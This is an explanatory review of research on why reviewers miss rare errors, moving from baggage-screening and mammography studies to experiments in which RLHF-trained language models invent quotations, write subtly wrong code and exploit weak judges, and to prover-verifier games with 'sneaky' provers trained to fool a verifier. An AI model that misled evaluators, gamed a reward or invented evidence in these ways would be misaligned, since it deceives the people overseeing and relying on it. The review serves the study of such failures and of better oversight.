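Every program in Braz and colleagues' security experiments had a vulnerability, and each of the BMJ's test papers had nine major errors. An airport security officer, by contrast, may check thousands of bags without seeing a gun or a bomb. In experiments with simulated baggage, psychologists have usually found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is called the *prevalence effect*. If other reviewers behave the same way, experiments with many planted flaws overstate the share of flaws people catch in ordinary work.

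### From 7% missed to 30%

In the best-known experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, 2005) asked volunteers to look for targets in computer images that somewhat resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers answered "present" or "absent" and then learned whether they were right. Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown report in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* (2013) that the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images had one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in 100 did. Almost all the errors were misses rather than false alarms.

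Wolfe and colleagues suggested that a long run of correct "absent" answers leads people to stop searching sooner, often before they have had time to find a target.

### When to say yes and when to stop looking

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, concluded that rarity changes the searcher's decision criterion and, separately, the *quitting threshold*. The decision criterion here is how much an item must look like a weapon before the searcher calls it one. The quitting threshold is the point at which a searcher who has found nothing stops looking and declares the bag safe.

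Suppose each bag holds 20 items. A searcher examines 19 of them, recognises 95% of the weapons they look at, and mistakes 0.5% of the harmless items for weapons. Because they look at only 95% of the weapons, they find about 90% of them overall. The table shows what happens if this person becomes stricter, quits earlier or does both, assuming that the evidence for weapons and for harmless items follows bell curves of equal width.

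| | Items examined | Weapons recognised when examined | Weapons missed | Safe bags flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 19 | 95% | 10% | 9% |
| Stricter criterion | 19 | 80% | 24% | 0.7% |
| Earlier quitting | 16 | 95% | 24% | 8% |
| Both | 16 | 80% | 36% | 0.6% |

A stricter criterion for reporting a target and quitting the search early each raise misses to 24% on their own. The stricter criterion also nearly eliminates false alarms, while quitting early has little benefit except saving time. Making people search longer would reduce only the misses caused by quitting early.

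Another result suggests that haste is not the whole explanation. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes Wolfe and Van Wert's summary of an experiment in which 98% of the simulated bags had a target. People answered "present" no faster than usual, although they should have if they were rushing their most frequent answer. They also raised more false alarms, as a looser criterion for answering "present" would predict.

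*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' criterion for reporting a target became stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because the less precise studies tended to report the largest effects. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons were left out because they lacked the necessary data.

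The shift was nearly one standard deviation larger when searchers learned after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, searchers are mostly told that "absent" was correct, so they learn to expect no target. In experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, rarity made people more reluctant to report a target only when they received feedback. Journal referees and code reviewers seldom learn right away what they missed, so rarity may affect them less than it affects laboratory volunteers.

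### Were the misses only slips?

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people often noticed the rare target but had already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among toys, birds, clothes, fruit and vegetables. None of them received feedback, and ten could reverse their last answer by pressing another key during the next image.

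| Images with a tool | Missed by group without correction key | Missed by group with key, before corrections | Missed by group with key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

At the lowest prevalence, people corrected well over half of their misses. After corrections, the miss rate was still 10% at low prevalence, compared with 4% at high prevalence. The difference was not statistically significant, but with ten people in the group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that prevalence has no effect on errors when people can correct their answers is therefore too strong.

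People still missed many rare targets when Wolfe's group, in earlier work, gave them "speeding tickets" for answering too fast. Fleck and Mitroff replied that people may have waited before starting to search rather than searched longer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then gave people a key to correct their answers in a harder baggage search, and people still missed a larger share of the weapons when weapons were rare.

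Eye tracking offers further evidence that many misses are not slips. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 32 students looked for two kinds of target, each present in 10% of images. In ordinary conditions they missed 32% of the targets. They had never looked directly at more than half of the targets they missed, so a chance to correct a hasty key press would probably not have helped in those cases.

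Fleck and Mitroff's participants averaged less than three seconds per image. Airport officers take three to five seconds, but radiologists usually take 30 to 90, so hasty key presses probably explain few of their misses. Fleck and Mitroff cited a study that found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy, but later evidence from a hospital suggests that there is one.

### Professionals at work

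Evans and colleagues planted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without in a hospital's normal work over nine months, so that cancers stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, a summary of the study, reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the session. The radiologists may also have searched harder in the session because they were more aware of being tested, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

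Trained airport officers also miss more weapons when weapons are rare. *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, in Scientific American, describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which officers looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of bags. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. The officers detected a larger share of the weapons in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Practice could explain part of the improvement, since both sets came late in the test.

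Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, also found the effect in professional screeners, who checked images for an hour in a laboratory. The European Union limits continuous screening to 20 minutes to prevent a decline in performance, but screeners who worked for the full hour did as well as those who took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes. In a four-month study at an airport, detection fell with time only when screeners were checking many images per minute. Shorter shifts therefore seem unlikely to solve the problem of rare targets.

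One kind of target can also be rare even when targets overall are not. Mitroff later studied players of a phone game, Airport Scanner, who looked for 78 kinds of illegal items in baggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players caught 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If reviewers behave similarly, a code reviewer who finds ordinary bugs every day could still miss a rare kind of vulnerability.

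### Bursts of common targets

Many attempted remedies have failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the image they had not looked at. Filming people as they searched improved their detection generally, but did not reduce the effect of rarity. Studies conflict on whether adding a second searcher helps. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled a target eliminated the effect, but they then also flagged an item in every harmless bag. When researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a target, the effect returned.

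In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tested seven remedies for missed rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, detection improved only when they interrupted the work with short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. When targets are rare, feedback makes people less willing to report one, but during a burst it leads them to expect targets. The bursts also increased false alarms.

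Becker and colleagues compared showing extra targets in one burst with scattering them through the work. Their 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 images, 10% of which had a T. Halfway through, half the students also searched a burst of 50 extra images, 25 of which had a T. The other students searched 50 extra images scattered throughout, all with a T. Both groups received feedback only on the extra images. Both methods raised detection in the ordinary images without noticeably increasing false alarms, and neither was clearly better.

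In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often each appeared among the planted targets. When all the planted targets were Ts, students got better at detecting Ts but not Os. In the eye-tracking experiment, people looked first at items resembling the more frequently planted target but did not examine more items overall, which may explain this result. Planting only one kind of flaw may therefore improve detection of only that kind.

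In the last experiment, 81 students looked for the same two letters, and only some of them received feedback on the planted targets. Across both groups, detection rose from 71% to 79% for the letter planted more often. It also rose from 67% to 70% for the other letter, but that increase could be due to chance. Students benefited even without feedback, but Becker and colleagues still recommend it. Without feedback, people miss about 30% of the planted targets, and the targets they miss cannot change what they expect.

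High prevalence is less useful as training before the work begins. Madhavan and colleagues trained students on sets of simulated bags in which 20%, 50% or 100% contained a weapon, then tested them on a set in which 20% did. With familiar weapons, the 20% group detected 72%, the 50% group 78% and the 100% group 71%. With unfamiliar weapons, training at 100% raised detection, but those students flagged 42% of the harmless bags, compared with 2% for the 20% group. The 100% group had never seen a harmless bag in training, so they had no practice in clearing one. In a third study, every group saw the same number of weapons during training. The 100% group no longer detected more weapons than the others, but still raised more false alarms.

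### Fictitious weapons in real bags

Airports already plant targets in live work through threat image projection (TIP), which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that a message tells officers whether they detected a fictitious weapon in time. Another message appears if they raise an alarm about a bag without one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) notes that many countries require TIP and that airports also use it to identify officers who detect too few threats.

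Buser compared officers' threat image projection (TIP) results with covert tests, in which people try to carry real threats through a checkpoint, and concluded that TIP can measure how well officers detect real threats. A reasonably reliable score needs about 100 fictitious weapons per officer. Airports add them to roughly 1–4% of images, so an officer would have to check between 2,500 and 10,000 bags. Buser also cites Riz à Porta and colleagues' finding that a third of TIP images look unrealistic, which means officers could score well by noticing that an image was edited, without recognising the weapon.

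Whether TIP helps officers detect real weapons is much less certain. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with TIP detected more threats than airports without it, but the two groups of airports may have differed in other ways. They also note that data on officers' TIP performance are classified, which makes it hard for outsiders to study how well the system works.

The benefit of planting targets in the laboratory may not carry over to airports, for two reasons. Becker and colleagues planted targets in a sixth to a quarter of the images, far more than airports do. Targets are still rare at the rates TIP uses, and Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of targets when only 1% of images contained one. The benefit also depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones, so a collection of familiar guns and knives might not help an officer notice an unusual bomb. However, Becker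 and colleagues used simple letters as targets, and they think a varied collection might help people search for weapons in general.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into breast screening did not improve detection over having two people read each case. Planting cases does make it possible to measure how much reviewers miss in normal work, when they are not expecting a test. Outside an airport, someone would also need to keep track of the planted flaws, because a fictitious gun disappears from the screen but a planted bug that a reviewer approves could end up in the finished program.

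### Rare errors in AI drafts

People who check a good AI system's work will also encounter errors rarely, and may miss them for that reason as well as because they trust the system. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and about the same share of the planted omissions. Those figures do not show whether the doctors would have caught a smaller share if mistakes had been rarer.

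To test how the error rate affects reviewers, researchers would need to vary the share of drafts that contain an error while keeping the errors the same. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a suitable task, in which a reviewer checks short financial briefs that contain either no defect or one planted wrong figure. The experimenter sets the error rate, decides what to tell the reviewer about it, and counts how many figures the reviewer looks up. The reviewer there was an AI model, but the same briefs could be given to people.

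## Language models trained on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a language model's mistakes harder for people to catch. Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) asked people to judge models' outputs from before and after RLHF. People accepted far more of the wrong outputs after RLHF. Critics have since found problems in the training that leave the cause of this result in doubt.

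### Correct, approved and rewarded

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The *oracle reward* is whether the output is correct, the *human reward* is the verdict of one person with limited time, and the *training reward* is the automatic score used in place of such verdicts during training. Determining the oracle reward requires careful experts with no time limit or a thorough set of tests, so it is usually too expensive to use in training.

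Training sometimes raises the score by producing outputs that are obviously bad, which does little harm because people notice immediately. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising system that was trained on a simple automatic score and wrote barely readable summaries.

The danger is greater when the automatic score reproduces a human weakness, such as believing confident arguments. Human approval then rises along with the training reward, even if the answers are no more accurate. Wen and colleagues call this "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended") to distinguish it from experiments in which researchers deliberately train or instruct a model to deceive.

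### The reading task and the programming task

In the reading task, the model received a question about a long passage and two possible answers, the right one and the most popular wrong one. It chose an answer and wrote an argument for it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 3,700 words.

The researchers trained two versions of this model, each with a different reward model. The *task-specific* reward model learned from people's judgements of arguments about such passages. The *general* reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask questions and compare two models' answers.

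In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests. The researchers did not have enough human ratings to train a reward model for this task. In a pilot study, people usually checked a program by trying a few simple inputs, 2.4 on average, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This score had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.49 for true correctness. Two people's verdicts on the same program had a correlation of 0.63.

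The evaluators were fairly skilled. For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They kept 35 after a trial round, dropping people with very low accuracy, especially those who simply agreed with the model. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept ten after dropping those who were careless or caught cheating.

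Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program. In the reading task they could consult the passage, and in the programming task they could run the program on inputs they chose. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody judged the same question twice. They stated how confident they were that the output was correct, and the researchers counted confidence above 50% as acceptance.

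Readers earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers who claimed full confidence earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong. Those who claimed 75% confidence earned $4 or $2, and those who answered "unsure" earned $2. A programmer with an even chance of being right could therefore expect $5 for claiming certainty, $3 for claiming 75% confidence and $2 for answering "unsure". The pay gave people a good reason to look for the truth, but also to overstate their confidence, and Wen and colleagues warn against reading the confidence figures as real probabilities.

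### More approval, but no more correct answers

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| False acceptance before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False acceptance after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

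Correctness barely changed. With the general reward, it fell by 1.8 percentage points while approval rose by 9.4. Nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong answers. The changes in approval, correctness and wrong verdicts imply that accepted wrong answers rose by 9.3 points as a share of all answers, while accepted right answers rose by only 0.1.

In the paper's abstract, Wen and colleagues say that false acceptance increased by 24.1% in the reading task and 18.3% in the programming task, meaning percentage points. The relative increase in wrong outputs accepted was about 60% in both tasks. With the task-specific reward, people judging the trained model's answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

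The researchers calculated false acceptance only from questions that a model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the trained models did not get these results by failing on harder questions. Probably about 100 questions in each setting met this condition, which makes each rise uncertain by roughly 13 points in either direction.

In the reading task, 71% of evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained with RLHF on the task-specific reward, and 76% did with the general reward. A few gullible people could not have produced this result. In the programming task, 90% made more mistakes, but with only ten evaluators the result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049).

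Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness and tested people on 160 of the same questions. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less than it did with the imitation rewards. RLHF training by itself therefore does not seem to make wrong outputs much more convincing, and the effect depends on the reward used.

### How the outputs misled people

In the reading task, the models invented quotations both before and after RLHF, but the later inventions were more convincing. One story was about Parks, an alien whose doctor examined him without becoming suspicious. The right explanation was that his species had almost the same anatomy as humans, but both versions of the model said his disguise was too good. The earlier version supported this with a garbled quotation, and the evaluator rejected it. After RLHF, the model invented a smooth passage in which the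 doctor pats Parks on the back and declares him a healthy human being. The evaluator agreed that this was direct evidence for the disguise, although it fits the right answer just as well.

The arguments also became more consistent. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other, so even someone who had not read the passage could notice the mistake. After RLHF, it more often argued for the same answer throughout, and its logical errors were harder to notice. In one case, the steps of its argument were all plausible, but one did not follow from the step before.

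These changes matter because three minutes is too short to read the whole passage. At 240 words a minute, its 3,700 words would take about 15 minutes. Evaluators had to rely partly on whether the argument sounded right, and RLHF removed many of the signs that it was wrong.

Programmers also had fewer of their usual clues that a program was wrong. They often began by scanning the code for lines that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote fewer such lines. Its incorrect programs were also harder to read, with more complicated branching and fewer *helper functions* (short, named pieces of code that each do one job).

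### A program that passed every test people tried

One programming problem starts with a list of numbers, each either 1 or −1, and a series of queries. Each query gives a stretch of the list, such as positions 2 to 5. The program must print 1 if the list could be rearranged so that the numbers in that stretch add up to zero, and 0 otherwise. It only has to check that the stretch has an even length and that the list contains enough 1s to fill half of it and enough −1s to fill the other half.

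Before RLHF, the model wrote a program that sorted the list and then looked only at the two numbers at the ends of the stretch, wrongly ignoring the stretch's length and everything in between. This rule was in a short function called `check`, where evaluators could easily find the mistake. The program passed 58.3% of the problem's real tests.

After RLHF, the model wrote a program with no helper functions. It sorts the queries by where they end, keeps a running total of the list, and decides each query by subtracting a single number from that total. It has at least three faults:

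- It takes no account of rearranging the list.
- It prints the answers in the sorted order of the queries instead of the original order.
- It always prints 0 for a stretch that reaches the end of the list.

The last fault appears when the list is 1 and −1. They add up to zero, so the answer for the whole list is 1, but the program prints 0.

The code was hard to follow, so evaluators relied on tests. The program passed every test they wrote but only 26.8% of the real ones. No evaluator can have tried the two-number list and worked out the right answer, because that would have revealed the error.

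The training reward helps explain this. Training rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, and the evaluators also wrote a few easy tests. The model never had access to the evaluators' tests, but training had favoured programs that work on the sort of input a hurried person would try. Wen and colleagues found other incorrect programs that passed between two and five of the evaluators' tests. Before RLHF, incorrect programs typically failed the first test.

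In two of the paper's other examples, the program written after RLHF was still wrong but passed more of the real tests than the earlier one (44.7% versus 34.2% in one example).

### Would more time have helped?

People tried at least as hard after RLHF as before. Programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model, compared with 540 seconds on each program from the earlier model, and wrote slightly more tests. Readers used their full three minutes with both models.

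These times also show that people were working close to the limit, which was only 600 seconds for programmers. Wen and colleagues never varied the limit, so their study can't show whether more time would have reduced false acceptance. More time might have let readers find the relevant part of the passage, or let programmers try more difficult inputs. But it might have helped less than expected, because among readers of the STAR-heart report, who had no time limit, those who spent longer found only slightly more discrepancies.

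### Flaws shaped by what reviewers miss

The errors in these outputs, sometimes called *emergent* flaws, were not planted. Training has made the errors that raters catch less common, so those that remain are not a typical sample of a model's mistakes.

False acceptance can rise this way even if reviewers catch each kind of error as often as before. Suppose half of a model's wrong outputs have crude errors, which reviewers accept 10% of the time, and half have subtle ones, which they accept 70% of the time. Overall, they accept 40% of the wrong outputs. If training changes the mix to 10% crude and 90% subtle, they accept 64%.

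A detection rate measured on planted bugs may overstate how often reviewers catch flaws in the outputs of a model trained on human approval. Contractors who insert bugs may make them subtle, but they do not adjust them thousands of times in response to what reviewers approve, as training does.

Wen and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested a *probe*, an automatic detector that looks for signs of a flawed program in a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had tried a probe on a model they had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared. Given one flawed and one sound program, that probe picked out the flawed one 99.3% of the time. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the models trained with RLHF. Wen and colleagues argue that researchers should test aids for human reviewers, such as AI-written critiques, on misleading errors of this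 kind.

### Missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first published in December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll questioned whether the training was realistic. They had planned to build on the original study and began by running its code for the reading task with the general reward. As in that study, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

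Chandna and colleagues found two likely reasons in the code. During training, the language model received only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the cut stories with the full ones, it judged that 86–88% of the cut stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so they could score how plausible the argument sounded but could not check it against the story.

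Under these conditions, the language model usually could not find the right answer and would have earned little extra reward for giving it. It could raise its reward mainly by making its arguments sound better.

Chandna and colleagues then retrained the language model, giving both it and the reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. In the original study, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

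They had also switched to a newer language model (Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2) and added instructions to reason before answering. To separate the effects, they kept these changes but went back to using truncated stories and a reward model that didn't see the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full stories were responsible for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even though information was missing again. This contradicts their statement that missing information was entirely responsible for the original decline. The newer model or the new instructions must have made some difference.

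They also did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, so although the retrained model gave more right answers, its remaining wrong answers could have become more convincing. Even then, the higher accuracy would have helped. If people accepted 70% of the wrong answers from a model that was right 72% of the time, about 20% of all its answers would be undetected errors. At the same acceptance rate, the figure would be 35% for a model that was right half the time.

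The criticism of the programming task is weaker. The experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain this model, and said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

### What the dispute leaves standing

Wen's team replied that it had built the flaws into the reward models deliberately. It argued that people with limited time cannot check a long story for every answer they rate, so a reward model that cannot see the story imitates realistic supervision. It added that training software commonly cuts long inputs and that many companies cannot afford to train on very long texts. The team still considered the deception unintended because it had never instructed the models to deceive people or rewarded them for doing so.

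Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions the cut stories or the missing ones. Earlier researchers also withheld the story from their human judges, but unlike the reward models, those judges had other help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine.

The reply is more convincing about the reward models than about the cut stories. Raters often judge claims they have no time to check, and a reward model trained on their ratings will have the same weakness. But a developer who wanted correct answers would not choose training questions that the model could rarely answer. The situation is not wholly artificial, since users do sometimes ask questions a model cannot answer, but such questions are unlikely to make up nearly nine in ten of those they ask. The paper's description of its training as a "standard RLHF pipeline" is therefore misleading, at least for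 the reading task.

The human results do not depend on this dispute. Evaluators worked under time limits, but they had the full passage or could run the program, and they still accepted many more wrong outputs from the trained models, whatever made those outputs convincing. It remains uncertain whether ordinary RLHF produces such outputs, and how often. The programming task gives somewhat better evidence that it could, but that task involved only ten evaluators and a hand-designed reward.

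### Later evidence

No published study appears to have repeated the human tests with models trained on complete information. Several related experiments address parts of the question.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise shoppers, using another language model to play the customer and rate the service. The chatbot had a table of the products' features, which the customer could not see. As training went on, satisfaction rose, but customers increasingly bought things that did not meet their needs. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot claimed that two of the three options had it, although its table showed that none did.

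Liang and colleagues also tested letting the simulated customer learn how the purchase had turned out before rating the advice. Training then improved both satisfaction and the quality of the purchases. This suggests that developers could collect better ratings by waiting until people know whether an answer worked, though that would not help when people never find out.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the highest rating, a 48% increase. In a shopping test, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements became more common.

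Newer and more capable models can also exploit a weak judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a smaller Gemini model as the judge. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. The judge also became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Unlike Wen's reward models, which lacked information, the judge had the whole problem and the solution. Adding an opponent that criticised each solution reduced this exploitation. Developers without an answer key would find it hard to know when to stop training, because approval can keep rising after accuracy starts to fall. Since the judge was an AI model, the experiment does not show whether the solutions would have fooled people.

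*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) examined publicly available models rather than ones trained for the experiment. Across 900 questions, the rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before *post-training* (the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant) to 56.7% after it. A rater who doesn't look up references can't tell invented ones from real ones, so rewards for well-sourced answers could encourage invention. But a post-trained model is also more likely to do what users ask, including supplying references it does not have. Naboulsi's conclusion on whether the reward caused the increase was "possibly, but not proven", because the study did not change the reward during training.

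A direct test would be to train one model with complete information and ordinary human ratings, then show evaluators wrong answers it gave before and after training. Giving some evaluators three minutes and others thirty would also show whether more time helps them catch the errors.

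## Solutions trained to be easy to check

Training on human approval can make a model's mistakes harder to catch. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to do the opposite and make a model's solutions to school-level maths problems easy for people to check, a property they call *legibility*. Their models, from the GPT-4 family, got many of these problems wrong. Today's models rarely do, so the study's accuracy figures are out of date.

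### Helpful and sneaky provers

The method uses a large model, the *prover*, which writes solutions, and a small one, the *verifier*, which scores how convincing they are. In the main experiment, the verifier's original training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The researchers had two goals, which real models can only come close to meeting. *Completeness* means that the prover's solutions are right and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects any wrong solution that a model like the prover could write.

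Training goes in rounds:

1. *Verifier training.* The researchers give the verifier equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and train it to score the right ones higher. They know which are right because every problem has an answer key.
2. *Prover training.* For each problem, the researchers tell the prover at random to be "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful role earns rewards for right solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role for wrong ones that do.
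3. *Next round.* The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training material, including the wrong ones that fooled it. Both models then restart from their original state, so only this material changes between rounds.

The reward depends on how far the verifier's score for a solution is above the average for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. If *d* is that distance, the rewards are:

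| Verifier's score | Helpful, right | Helpful, wrong | Sneaky, right | Sneaky, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average by *d* | +*d* | −*d* | −*d* | +*d* |
| Average or below | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A correct solution that fails to convince the verifier therefore earns a penalty, even in the helpful role. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. The two roles soon developed different writing styles, and the researchers suspect the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of the mistakes.

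### A sneaky solution

One problem in the paper is about Tom and Jerry, who want to paint rooms of 600, 300 and 250 square feet and split the cost equally. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers up to 400 square feet. In the third round, the sneaky prover reasoned as follows:

1. The rooms add up to 1,150 square feet.
2. 1,150 ÷ 400 = 3.25, so they need four gallons.
3. Four gallons cost $200.
4. Each of them pays $100.

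Only the division is wrong. It should give 2.875, which means three gallons and $75 each. Every later step follows correctly from the mistake, so a reader who checks only whether the argument makes sense will accept it.

Sneaky solutions from earlier rounds were often cruder. One in OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. But some later ones were crude too. Another third-round solution that the verifier scored highly counts 14 days between 1 November and 28 February, because it gives November 11 days. The small verifier model could therefore still accept mistakes that few people would miss.

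### Forty-five seconds per solution

For the main human test, Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 paid contractors to judge whether solutions were valid. The contractors had 45 seconds for each one and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. The researchers randomly assigned them equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training. They paid the contractors for completing the task and did not tell them whether their judgements were right. The test produced 15,983 judgements, and the researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than guessing.

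As training went on, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the last round, the model had become better at solving problems, and the contractors were about as accurate as they had been with solutions from the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The "improvement" in the paper's title is relative to earlier rounds and to a model trained only to be correct.

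The wrong solutions in this test were the helpful prover's own mistakes, so their flaws were natural, not planted. The researchers reported a single accuracy figure for right and wrong solutions combined, so it is unclear whether people caught more of the wrong solutions or only became more willing to accept the right ones.

The evidence on sneaky solutions, in which the prover planted flaws as instructed, is much weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors, who had one minute per solution. They caught a fairly high share at first, but their accuracy fell in later rounds. However, they judged the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may have lowered their accuracy, or practice may have hidden an even larger fall. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed, but the paper's abstract reports the fall without that warning.

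### Trained only to be correct

The researchers also trained a prover with no verifier, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. According to OpenAI, contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. The contractors' accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve.

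Wen and colleagues got a different result when they trained models directly on correctness. False acceptance rose much less than it did with rewards that imitated human approval. The length of training may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped training earlier, with a less accurate but more readable model, so their comparison may make training for correctness look worse than it has to.

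The model trained to write easily checked solutions solved 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. OpenAI says the method kept half of the gain from training for correctness, which would put the starting model at about 40%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. They suggested avoiding it by letting one model find the answer by whatever method works best and training a second to turn the first model's working into a readable solution.

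Kim and Lee tried this with small, older models. Their solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and 56.9% after a "translator" rewrote its solutions. A single model trained with the ordinary game got 22.3%, though Kim and Lee note that it had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which may have held it back. The translator also made the solutions shorter and more structured, but it had to keep the solver's answer even when that was wrong, which was 43% of the time. Kim and Lee did not test any people, so it is unknown whether people could spot the mistakes in the rewritten solutions.

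### Can a small model stand in for a person?

OpenAI's method assumes that a solution a small model can check will also be easier for a person to check. The main test supports this for one kind of problem and one size of verifier. When the verifier was ten times smaller, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were mostly right but hard to read. The settings may have been poorly tuned for these sizes, but the results suggest that the verifier has to be weaker than the prover, but not too much weaker. Nobody knows what size of verifier a person would correspond to.

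A better verifier also does not guarantee solutions that are easier for people to check. In another version of the game, the prover had no roles and earned rewards only for convincing the verifier. The verifier generally became harder to fool over the rounds, but people's accuracy did not change significantly. This result also comes from the flawed pilot.

Reasoning that helps a weak model may even slow a person down. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models the first part of a larger model's reasoning and measured how often they then reached the right answer. Kimi-K2-Thinking's reasoning helped them more than that of any of the other 11 models tested, but it was also among the longest and most repetitive, and a person with 45 seconds would struggle to read it.

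On hard enough problems, a weak verifier may be useless. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model questioned the larger Sonnet model about 513 problems from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects. Haiku accepted 32.1% of the wrong initial answers and 25.0% of the right ones, a gap that chance could explain. A Gemini model checking a GPT model did much better, accepting 36.9% of the wrong answers and 73.5% of the right ones. The researchers had not trained either prover to be checkable. But if a verifier cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, training a prover to convince it creates little incentive to make mistakes visible.

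### Tests of layout

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested people on solutions from a model trained with a prover-verifier game. Several studies from those years have tested whether people catch more errors when the reasoning is formatted differently.

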